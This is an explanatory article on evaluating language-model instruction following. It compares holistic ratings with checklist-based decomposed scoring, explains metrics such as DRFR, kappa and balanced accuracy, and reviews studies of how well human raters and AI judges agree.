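# Scoring Each Requirement or the Whole Response: Two Ways to Judge Instruction Following

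## What are the two ways of judging whether an instruction was followed?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asked, in the form the user asked for. A request for ten one-sentence reviews, five of them favourable, sets several conditions, and a model can satisfy some and miss others. Developers measure how often models meet such conditions to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. A short program can check a few kinds of condition, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Most others, such as a respectful tone or a summary that covers the main points, require a reader who understands the text.

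Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers now give much of this work to an AI judge, a language model that evaluates another model's response to an instruction. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

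An AI judge or a human rater can assess whether a response followed an instruction in two ways. In holistic judging, the judge gives the whole response one rating or chooses the better of two responses. In decomposed scoring, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each requirement (a single condition the instruction sets), and a formula combines these verdicts into a score.

### One verdict on the whole response

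A rating is a number on a fixed scale. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) used a typical scale, from 1 to 5, in *INFOBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 instructions. An irrelevant response gets a 1, a relevant one that lacks critical details or contains inaccuracies gets a 3, a mostly accurate one with slight errors gets a 4, and one that fits the request perfectly gets a 5. The rating depends heavily on whether the rater considers a fault slight or critical, and the scale includes no rule for deciding which it is.

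In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models need 45 comparisons per instruction, and a hundred need 4,950. Rating each response separately scales better, though Zheng and colleagues warned that ratings may miss subtle differences between two responses and may shift when the judge model changes. Judges also tend to favour whichever response comes first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, once in each order.

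Neither form shows what went wrong. Qin and colleagues criticized overall ratings for this, and added that evaluators struggle to agree when a response does only part of what the instruction asks. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), who present *Prosa*, a benchmark built from real Brazilian Portuguese chats, argue that the judge's task is difficult because it must combine many considerations into one number, which only a strong judge does reliably. A yes/no question about one criterion is easier to answer and easier for someone else to check.

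The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates the turn towards explicit criteria to around 2023, when models were taking on more complicated instructions and GPT-4 was a good enough evaluator to make detailed checking practical. The idea is older and comes from marking students' work. Educators distinguish holistic marking schemes, or rubrics, from analytic ones, which score several broad qualities separately. The survey puts "atomic" rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes/no proposition, at the opposite end of the range from holistic ones. Decomposed scoring of instruction following is usually atomic.

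### Splitting an instruction into questions

One of the harder instructions in INFOBENCH asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number. A two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and the key points must follow. The benchmark turns this into a checklist of eight questions, which in slightly shortened form are:

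1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review just one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary come after the reviews?
7. Does the summary consist of two sentences?
8. Does it capture the reviews' overall sentiment and key points?

A subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked that every question was clear and covered a single point. If even one review out of ten runs to a second sentence, the answer to question 3 is NO, the same answer as if all ten did. The answer is also NO when the response lacks the information needed to answer a question, so a response with no summary fails questions 6, 7 and 8. A plain count ignores the fact that requirements can depend on one another.

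A program could answer question 5, but question 8 takes judgement. An easier instruction in the same benchmark asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Its three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. Qin and colleagues concede that people will struggle to agree on what "helpful" means. Decomposition does not resolve that disagreement, but it confines it to the third question, so it doesn't affect the verdict on whether the text is a questionnaire.

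### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine the verdicts is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR, which Qin and colleagues introduced. It is the number of requirements met across the whole test set, divided by the number of requirements in the test set:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets the $j$-th of them and 0 otherwise.

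Suppose a model's questionnaire meets 2 of its 3 requirements and its set of hotel reviews meets 7 of 8. The DRFR is (2 + 7) / (3 + 8) = 9/11, or 0.82. Another common score averages the ratios for each response, which gives (0.67 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.77. The DRFR is higher because it pools the requirements, which gives more weight to the hotel reviews, since they supply eight of the eleven. A third score, the all-pass rate, is the share of responses that meet every requirement. Here it is 0 because each response missed one requirement.

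Papers use many names for these scores. *CFBench* (2024), another instruction-following benchmark, calls the average of the ratios the "Constraint Satisfaction Rate", and *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to follow several constraints at once, calls it the "Soft Success Rate". An early example of the all-pass rate is the "Hard Satisfaction Rate" in *FollowBench* (2023), which adds constraints to an instruction one level at a time.

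The choice of score can change how good a model looks. In *CFBench*, OpenAI's o1-preview met 87% of the constraints in an average instruction but met all of them in only 63% of instructions. On the harder half of the test, the two figures were 81% and 46%. Most of such a gap arises because small chances of failure add up across requirements. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the rest, would meet all eight hotel-review requirements only 43% of the time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) treats the all-pass rate as the one that matters in deployment, because in practice all the constraints have to hold together. That seems right for a form that a computer will reject if one field is missing. For a draft that a person will edit anyway, a response with one fault is much more useful than one with seven, but the all-pass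 rate scores both as failures.

A holistic judge may also rank responses differently from a count of requirements. For example, one set of hotel reviews, response A, might have the right mix of praise and complaint but include a two-sentence review and a three-sentence summary, so it fails questions 3 and 7 and meets 6 of 8 requirements. Response B follows every format rule, but all ten reviews are glowing, so it fails only question 4 and scores higher, with 7 of 8. A judge using the 1–5 scale could reasonably give A a 4, for slight errors, and B a 3, because half of the reviews the user wanted are missing. Whether that judge has made a mistake or noticed something the count doesn't capture depends on what the user needed the reviews for. DRFR weights every requirement equally, while a holistic judge can weight them differently without disclosing how.

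### Four set-ups that are easy to confuse

The contrast between one rating and eight verdicts hides some arrangements in between, and papers name them inconsistently.

A judge can give a holistic score from the instruction and the response alone, in which case it has to work out what the instruction requires. The prompt can also include a checklist, here the eight questions, but the judge still returns a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this "implicit aggregation", because the judge combines the criteria in its own way. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a narrower version, in which the judge reports the fraction of items that the response satisfies, such as 6/8, without saying which ones.

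In all-at-once checking, the judge reads all eight questions and returns eight verdicts in one reply. In one-at-a-time checking, each question goes to the judge in a separate call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RubricEval* that a judge working through a whole list is more likely to miss an item or let one verdict interfere with another. But separate checking takes more calls. INFOBENCH has 500 instructions with 2,250 questions in total, so checking them one at a time takes 2,250 calls for each model tested, compared with 500 for all-at-once checking. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for this kind of evaluation, offers both methods.

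| Set-up | Checklist in the prompt | What the judge returns | Calls for the hotel reviews | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score without a checklist | None | One rating or choice | 1 | "Single answer grading" in Zheng and colleagues; "Direct-Likert" in Gunjal and colleagues |
| Holistic score after reading a checklist | All items | One rating or choice | 1 | "Implicit aggregation" in Gunjal and colleagues; "direct assessment" in Pombal and colleagues |
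| All-at-once checking | All items | Eight verdicts | 1 | "Checklist-level" in Pan and colleagues; "batch mode" in Zhou and Tan |
| One-at-a-time checking | One item per call | One verdict per call | 8 | "Rubric-level" in Pan and colleagues; "item mode" in Zhou and Tan |

The AI judge that Qin and colleagues used doesn't exactly match any of these rows. They asked GPT-4 the questions one after another in a single conversation, so its earlier answers remained in the context. They found that this worked better than asking all the questions at once or asking each one independently. They also left the original instruction out of the prompt because they assumed the questions already covered it.

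These details matter when someone claims that decomposed scoring beats holistic judging. If one-at-a-time checking does better than a holistic score without a checklist, the improvement might come from the written list, the explicit verdicts or the separate calls. A researcher has to compare holistic scores with and without the list to measure its effect, and all-at-once with one-at-a-time checking to measure the effect of separate calls. Pombal and colleagues gave every judge the same criteria, including the judges that made pairwise choices, so their results can show the effect of the verdict format but not the value of having a list.

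A reference answer, a known good response that the judge can consult, can be added to any of the four set-ups. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt but in only 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write most of their checklists with access to reference answers, so a judge using one of those checklists indirectly gets some of the reference's content.

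### Measuring agreement, and why it differs from being right

Most evidence about the two methods consists of several kinds of agreement figures. Suppose a careful human and an AI judge each check whether responses meet the same 20 requirements. The human finds that 16 are met and 4 are not. The AI judge outputs YES for 15 of the 16 that are met, but also for 3 of the 4 that are not.

Raw agreement is the share of cases where the verdicts match. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives it as the basic measure of agreement with humans. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%, which is the same score a judge would get by saying YES to everything.

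Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The human says YES 80% of the time and the judge 90%. If both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would both say YES in 72% of cases and both say NO in 2%, so chance alone yields 74%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that always says YES gets exactly 0. This is Cohen's version, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the best known of the chance-corrected measures, and Fleiss's version extends the idea to more than two raters. The definition of chance matters, however. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, lists several, and one of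 them imagines each rater tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same 20 verdicts would give a kappa of 0.6.

Balanced accuracy treats the human's verdicts as correct and averages the judge's accuracy on the requirements that were met and on those that were failed. The judge was right on 15 of the 16 requirements that the responses met (94%) and on 1 of the 4 that they failed (25%), so its balanced accuracy is 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the three figures, this one shows the judge's weakness most clearly, because the point of checking requirements is largely to catch failures.

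For ratings, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a human scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never gave any response the same score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, Spearman's compares rank orders, and Kendall's counts the pairs of responses that both raters put in the same order. A high correlation is enough for ranking models, but it cannot show that a model has reached a fixed standard.

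Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that AI judges should be chosen by their balanced accuracy rather than by other metrics. In one case, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were acceptable, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, which is the average of the two rates.

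Their reason for siding with A is that evaluators mostly want to compare models. If a share $x$ of a model's responses truly contains violations, a judge will report

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

where TPR is the share of real violations it catches and FPR the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags. A true difference between two models therefore shrinks by a factor of TPR − FPR. For judge A that factor is 0.61, so a real gap of 10 percentage points shows up as about 6. For judge B it shows up as about 5. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with this factor, whatever the share of violations in the sample. Kappa lacks that stability. A judge that is right on 90% of both kinds of case has a kappa of 0.80 when the two kinds are equally common, and of only 0.43 when one of them makes up 5% of the sample.

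Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so two raters can have a high kappa and both be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives an example from the assessment of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but the AI judges' consensus did not match the humans'.

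Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because their mistakes overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Under the standard formula for correlated observations, ten such judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and the judges' shared mistakes before relying on their consensus.

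## Do human raters agree more when they score each requirement?

The main evidence that raters agree more when they score each requirement comes from INFOBENCH. Qin and colleagues asked three experts in natural language processing to judge the same responses both ways. The responses came from five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-7B) and covered 50 of the benchmark's 500 instructions, 25 easy and 25 hard. The experts first rated the responses from 1 to 5, then answered the YES/NO questions on each instruction's checklist.

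Ratings and verdicts are different kinds of data, so Qin and colleagues turned both into pairwise outcomes. For every instruction and every expert, they took the models two at a time and recorded a win for one of them or a tie. With direct scoring, the response with the higher rating won. With decomposed scoring, the winner was the response that met a larger share of the requirements. Five models form ten pairs, so the 50 instructions produced 500 pairs, each with an outcome from all three experts. Agreement on these outcomes, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was much higher with the checklists:

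| Method | Easy set | Hard set | All 50 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring (1–5) | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Decomposed scoring | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |
| Gain | 0.296 | 0.191 | 0.248 |

If wins, losses and ties were equally common, the overall kappas would mean that two experts agreed on the outcome for about 52% of pairs with ratings and 69% with checklists. That is a large gain, but they would still disagree on nearly a third of pairs with checklists.

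Qin and colleagues stress the hard set in their introduction, but their figures show a larger gain in agreement on the easy set. This is surprising because hard instructions average 6.3 requirements and easy ones 2.7, so a checklist should help more on the hard set, where a rater has more to keep in mind. Qin and colleagues also describe the easy set's requirements as often ambiguous and subjective, which should make verdicts less consistent there. The difference may be due to chance. Each set has only 25 instructions, and the ten pairs from one instruction share the same five responses, so they provide less information than ten separate comparisons would. The paper lists the small sample as a limitation but gives no margins of error.

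### Other reasons for the higher agreement

Ties may also raise agreement when experts score each requirement. Suppose two models both write a sound questionnaire for hotel guests, and each expert answers YES to all three questions for both. All three experts then record a tie. On the 1–5 scale, the first expert might give both a 5, the second might prefer one because it is better organized, and the third might prefer the other because it is friendlier. A short checklist allows few possible scores, and good responses will often share the top one, which could explain the strong result on the easy set. Kappa partly corrects for this, since frequent ties raise the agreement expected by chance. But Qin and colleagues don't report how often each method produced ties, so the size of the effect is unknown.

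The experts in this example disagree about organization and friendliness, which were not part of the instruction. A checklist avoids that disagreement by leaving those qualities out. This helps anyone who only wants to measure instruction following, but it means some of the extra agreement comes from asking a narrower question. Experts using the 1–5 scale also had to mark down inaccuracies, while the checklists covered only the instructions' explicit requirements. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider truthfulness.

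The checklist writers had also settled some disagreements before the experiment began, because two experts had to agree that each question was clear. The kappa of 0.532 therefore measures how consistently people apply a finished list, not whether two people would write the same list.

There is some evidence that people agree less about what belongs on a checklist. For *XIFBench*, a multilingual benchmark, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the checklists, and two annotators judged whether each of 60 lists covered everything its instruction asked for. The annotators agreed on 95% of the lists, and both judged 93.3% complete. These percentages imply that they disagreed about three lists and both found only one incomplete, which gives a kappa of about 0.38 despite the high raw agreement.

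The fixed order in the INFOBENCH experiment is another weakness. Qin and colleagues put the ratings first so that the detailed questions wouldn't influence the ratings. But the experts had then already judged every response before they reached the checklists, and a second reading could raise agreement under any method. The experiment also had no condition in which experts read the checklist and then gave a single rating, so it can't distinguish the effect of reading the list from the effect of giving separate verdicts.

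Raters can disagree even when they share a written standard. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers rated responses from 1 to 5, with two people rating each response. They had a scoring rubric, a reference answer that would score 5, and half an hour of training. The two raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points about 17% of the time. Five-point ratings offer more ways to disagree than yes/no verdicts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with INFOBENCH's. Still, they give some reason to think the checklist alone didn't produce INFOBENCH's gain.

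### Evidence from other tasks

Several studies besides INFOBENCH also found higher agreement with finer judgements. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek et al., 2024) reports that expert raters agreed more when they tested responses against explicit criteria than when they stated an overall preference. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), on computer-generated medical notes, reports much higher agreement than an earlier study that counted errors, although the two studies used different data and numbers of annotators.

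*LongEval* (2023) compared two ways of judging whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. Annotators either rated a whole summary on a 100-point scale or gave a yes/no verdict on each small unit of it, which the researchers then averaged. The averaged scores varied less between annotators. Some of that improvement probably comes from the averaging itself, because disagreements about individual units can cancel out. The same can happen with a checklist. If one expert fails a set of hotel reviews only on question 3 and another fails it only on question 7, both score it 7 out of 8 even though they disagree about two questions.

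*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of marking students' answers, found that human raters often agreed more on the overall score than on individual criteria. This shows that people can agree on a total without agreeing on its parts. The finding doesn't contradict INFOBENCH, which compared two ways of reaching an overall judgement.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful design. Six physicians evaluated answers to 100 patients' questions. Each question had one answer from a doctor and two from language models, and three physicians evaluated each answer. The physicians alternated between rating whole answers and rating individual sentences, so neither method always came second.

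Rating each sentence instead of the whole answer raised agreement on correctness from a kappa of 0.74 to about 0.9, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low for whole answers, at 0.24, and for sentences it depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a reader can check a medical claim one sentence at a time, but that relevance depends on several parts of the text and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. Rating sentences also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239.

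The fall in agreement on relevance may not carry over to checklists, because this experiment split up the answer rather than the instruction. A rater answering a checklist question such as "Does the summary capture the reviews' key points?" can still consider the whole response. The experiment does show, however, that smaller judgements aren't always easier.

### How often people agree on a single requirement

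INFOBENCH's pairwise kappas don't show how often the experts agreed on individual questions, but an appendix partly does. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, one expert disagreed with the other two about at least two of the five responses.

Qin and colleagues also gave the questions to crowd workers, whose majority verdicts matched the experts' 84% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4. When they converted the verdicts into pairwise outcomes, the crowd workers matched the experts on only 52% of pairs and picked the opposite winner on 14%. When two responses have nearly the same score, one different verdict can turn a tie into a win.

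*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called ComplexBench and reports how often human annotators agreed with an automatic method that combines GPT-4 with programmed rules. Agreement on single questions was 87.8% overall, 95.4% on questions that a rule could settle, such as those about length, and 86.3% on the rest. The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators, so these results don't show whether human raters agree more when they score each requirement.

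XIFBench's headline figure, 94.7%, also measures agreement between people and a machine, and it is probably higher than it would be if the verdicts were independent. Li and colleagues asked two annotators whether GPT-4o's verdicts were right and showed them GPT-4o's notes on the response. People tend to accept an answer they are shown more often than they would reach it on their own. In RubricEval, Pan and colleagues had two people label 160 items independently and resolve their differences by discussion. The resulting labels matched the benchmark's automatic ones 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, but this also measures agreement between people and a machine.

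Two benchmarks do measure agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a chatbot's response contained a specified violation. They agreed on 88.9% of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), which tests models in role-play, seven annotators marked 600 checklist items as completed or failed and reached a kappa of 0.73.

Physicians agreed much less on HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, each case being one criterion applied to one response. Most cases had only two graders, and 77% of all verdicts were positive, so kappa works out at roughly 0.37. Yes/no questions about single criteria therefore don't guarantee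 high agreement, even among experts.

### What people still dispute

Raters disagree partly because some requirements involve vague quantities or matters of taste. Qin and colleagues give two examples, a letter of "around 250 words" and an "appealing" title. Two raters can agree that a letter has 280 words and still disagree about whether that is "around 250."

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether HealthBench physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for those about seeking more context. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians barely changed the overall rate, so individual strictness also mattered little. Most of the variation depended on the particular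 case, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably remove only a small part of the disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. When the conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% without such uncertainty. When the conversation was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and on whether the response conveyed that, but each may fill in a patient's missing age or symptoms differently. Still, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

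Physicians also agreed more on responses that were clearly good or clearly bad than on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality with the same verdicts they used to measure disagreement, which automatically produces part of this pattern, but a smaller effect remained when they left out the case in question. Judging whole responses also gets easier when one is clearly better. On LLMBar, whose creators chose pairs in which one response objectively follows the instruction better, people agree closely without a checklist.

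A strict rule like INFOBENCH's can reduce disputes over borderline cases. Wen and colleagues also adopted one, and ruled out verdicts such as "basically correct". Such a rule helps when two annotators see the same small fault but disagree on whether to forgive it, though it doesn't help them decide whether 280 words is a fault.

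## Do AI judges match human raters better when they score each requirement?

GPT-4 agreed with the experts 89% of the time on INFOBENCH's checklist questions, which is a good result for an AI judge. It doesn't show that the checklists helped, because Qin and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowd workers, not with GPT-4 rating whole responses.

GPT-4 did better on the easy set (93%) than on the hard set (87%). It matched the experts' outcome on 59% of pairs and picked the opposite winner on 3%, far less often than the crowd workers did. GPT-4 took about an hour and cost $19.40 for 50 instructions, while the experts took 24 hours and cost an estimated $1,416.

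The 89% may be high partly because models meet most requirements. In a later run, GPT-4 judged that six newer models met between 78% and 89% of INFOBENCH's requirements. If the experts had answered YES about as often, a judge that always answered YES would have done roughly as well as the crowd workers. The experts probably answered YES less often, because their sample included a weak model, Alpaca-7B.

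GPT-4 made some mistakes that a holistic judge might have avoided. One model was asked to write an eviction notice for a tenant named John Smith, but it only repeated the request in the past tense. When the checklist asked whether the notice included the tenant's name, GPT-4 answered YES, although there was no notice. GPT-4's prompt did not include the original instruction, which may have made the copying harder to spot. In another case, GPT-4 judged that a 17-character string had exactly 20 characters.

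Zhou and Tan tested checklists with newer models in 2026, but again without a holistic judge for comparison, so their results don't show whether scoring each requirement improves agreement with human raters. They took 100 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preferred response. GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist for each instruction, and GPT-5 scored both responses against it. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With a second method, which writes the checklist questions by contrasting good and bad candidate responses, it scored higher in 70 pairs, lower in 16 and the same in 14. Counting each tie as half right, the two methods were right 82.5% and 77% of the time. GPT-5 also scored 100 news summaries with checklists that covered general qualities such as coherence and fluency, and the Pearson correlations with expert ratings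 ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

### Comparisons with an overall score

Wen and colleagues tested both methods with the same judge, GPT-4. For 500 pairs of responses to ComplexBench instructions, human annotators chose the better response or a tie. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 and also answered the checklist questions, with programmed rules checking matters such as length and keywords. The ratings matched the annotators' choice in 51.2% of pairs, and the checklist scores matched it in 61.4%.

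About two-fifths of that gain came from how Wen and colleagues combined the verdicts. Many ComplexBench instructions contain conditions. One asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. A response that follows the wrong branch automatically fails every question about the right one. If an instruction sets several tasks in sequence, a failure in an early task counts against the later ones. When Wen and colleagues ignored these dependencies and just counted the verdicts, agreement fell to 57.4%, but the verdicts still matched human raters on 31 more pairs than the ratings did.

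The programmed rules account for some of the remaining gain. On questions that a rule can settle, GPT-4 alone matched human verdicts 82.0% of the time, 13 points less than with the rules. These questions made up only 17% of the total, so the rules raised overall agreement on single questions by two points.

Wen and colleagues also converted each overall rating into verdicts on individual questions by treating any rating above 5 as a YES to every question. These verdicts matched the human ones 75.2% of the time. The method was bound to do badly, because one number can't show which requirements a response failed.

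The result for pairs is better evidence because the checklist scores agreed more with the annotators even though the annotators compared whole responses, which should have favored the holistic ratings. However, GPT-4 rated each response without seeing the other, using a prompt from Zheng and colleagues' work on general chat quality. A holistic judge that compared the two responses directly, with instructions to focus on what the user asked for, might have narrowed the gap.

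Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, found a larger difference on legal questions. Their method, DeCE, needs a reference answer in which an attorney has separated the information a good answer must contain from merely helpful material. A language model turns the required information into a checklist and finds the share of items that the response meets, called recall ($R$). It also breaks the response into separate claims and legal authorities and finds the share that the reference answer supports, called precision ($P$). The two shares can be combined into a score called F2, which gives more weight to recall:

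$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

A response that meets 3 of 4 requirements and has support for 4 of its 6 claims gets an F2 of 0.73.

DeCE's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single rating from 0 to 4 by the same judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both judges saw the reference answer, so access to it doesn't explain the gap. Splitting up the judgement doesn't fully explain it either, because RAGChecker, an older method that also breaks answers into claims and checks them against the reference, reached only 0.38. One difference is that RAGChecker treats every claim as equally important, while DeCE's checklist contains only what the attorney considered essential.

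The experts' scores also favoured DeCE because they were calculated in the same way as its own. The experts judged 100 responses for how many criteria each one met and how accurate it was, rather than giving overall ratings, and Yu and colleagues calculated F2 from those judgements. They chose F2, which gives more weight to recall than to precision, partly because DeCE's recall matched the experts' judgements better than its precision did (0.80 against 0.69). Only one expert judged each response, so the experiment can't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

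In *SCAN* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was right 56.9% of the time when it gave each response one score, and 61.3% when it split the judgement into criteria. Accuracy rose to 64.7% when the criteria came from comparing responses by several different models, and to 69.6% when the judge could also consult baseline answers. This suggests that splitting the judgement accounted for only about 4 of the 13 points gained.

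### Working through a checklist before an overall verdict

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, ran a broader test with less favourable results. They used 885 response pairs from LLMBar, where the judge had to pick the response that people preferred, and the 250 INFOBENCH responses that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, using six methods:

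| Method | How GPT-4o writes the checklist | Average items on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Precise yes/no questions about what the instruction clearly requires | 4.6 |
| Specify | As in the baseline, but with possible correct answers in mind | 5.1 |
| Length × 0.5 | Half as many questions as the baseline | 2.3 |
| Length × 1.5 | One and a half times as many questions | 7.0 |
| Self-refine | GPT-4o criticizes its baseline checklist and rewrites it | 4.6 |
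| Ticking | A prompt from an earlier paper on checklists, without its examples | 4.9 |

Each judge assessed every case ten times. Without a checklist, it explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict. With a checklist, it marked each item "yes", "no" or "n/a" and then gave an overall verdict. Because no formula added up the answers, a judge could mark three items "no" and still give the response a 5. The experiment therefore tests whether a checklist improves an overall verdict, not whether counting the requirements a response meets is more accurate than giving an overall verdict.

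Furuhashi and colleagues expected checklists to help most when a judge was inconsistent. Suppose a judge without a checklist prefers response A seven times and response B three times. With a threshold of three, the judge gets a checklist for this pair because the less popular response has at least three votes. Pairs with fewer than three votes for the less popular response keep their original verdict. For ratings, they applied the threshold to the standard deviation of the ten scores.

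On LLMBar, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, compared with the two or three expected by chance. All six methods made a significant difference for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, five did for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen2.5-32B, but none did for the other four judges. Model size doesn't explain which judges benefited, since Gemma-2-9B did and the larger Gemma-2-27B didn't.

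On INFOBENCH, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Using a checklist for every response also gave mixed results. Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges on LLMBar but for none on INFOBENCH, where the baseline checklist did worst for half of the judges. No method of writing checklists was best throughout.

The quality of the human judgements may partly explain the difference. LLMBar's annotators agreed on more than 90% of pairs, while INFOBENCH's experts often disagreed about their ratings. Furuhashi and colleagues treated the rounded average of three such ratings as the right answer, so even a much better judge would have had trouble getting a higher score. The INFOBENCH sample was also smaller.

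### Items that pull the judge away from people

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked at which checklists, and which items on them, brought a judge closer to the human scores. They used only Qwen2.5-7B for this because removing items one by one takes many runs. They began by measuring how much a whole checklist helped:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = |s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{none}}| - |s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{all}}|$$

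Here $s_{\text{human}}$ is the average human score, and $s_{\text{none}}$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's average scores without and with the checklist. Suppose people gave a response 5, and the judge gave it 5 without the checklist and 3 with it. The result is 0 − 2 = −2, so the checklist made the judge worse. Next, the researchers removed one item at a time from the checklists that had helped or harmed the judge most. If removing a question about word count raised the judge's score from 3 to 3.4, closer to the human score of 5, that question counted as harmful.

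In the harmful checklists, removing an item brought the judge's ratings closer to people's for 42.0% of items on LLMBar and 40.7% on INFOBENCH, though most of the effects were small. In the helpful checklists, 53.5% of items on LLMBar and all 56 on INFOBENCH were useful. The INFOBENCH result may partly reflect how the checklists were selected. Furuhashi and colleagues kept only those that had moved the judge at least 1.5 points closer to people on a five-point scale, and after such an unusually good result, almost any change is likely to widen the gap.

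Furuhashi and colleagues examined about 200 of the most harmful items by hand and considered more than 85% of them usable. They also compared the INFOBENCH items with the checklists that Qin and colleagues' experts had written. Of the 102 harmful items, 75 (74%) had a human-written equivalent, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful ones (52%). Evidently, experts write some checklist questions that make this judge agree less with other experts' overall ratings.

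Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent and that evaluators need clearer criteria. That is plausible, but there are two other explanations. People may notice that a letter is too long but consider it unimportant, in which case the question is valid but gets too much weight. Or the question may deserve its weight, but the judge answers it incorrectly. A 7-billion-parameter model may well misjudge whether a letter has about 250 words, and such errors also make its scores differ from human ratings. Comparing the judge's answers on each item with human answers would help to separate these explanations, but the removal test used only overall scores.

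### Where the criteria come from

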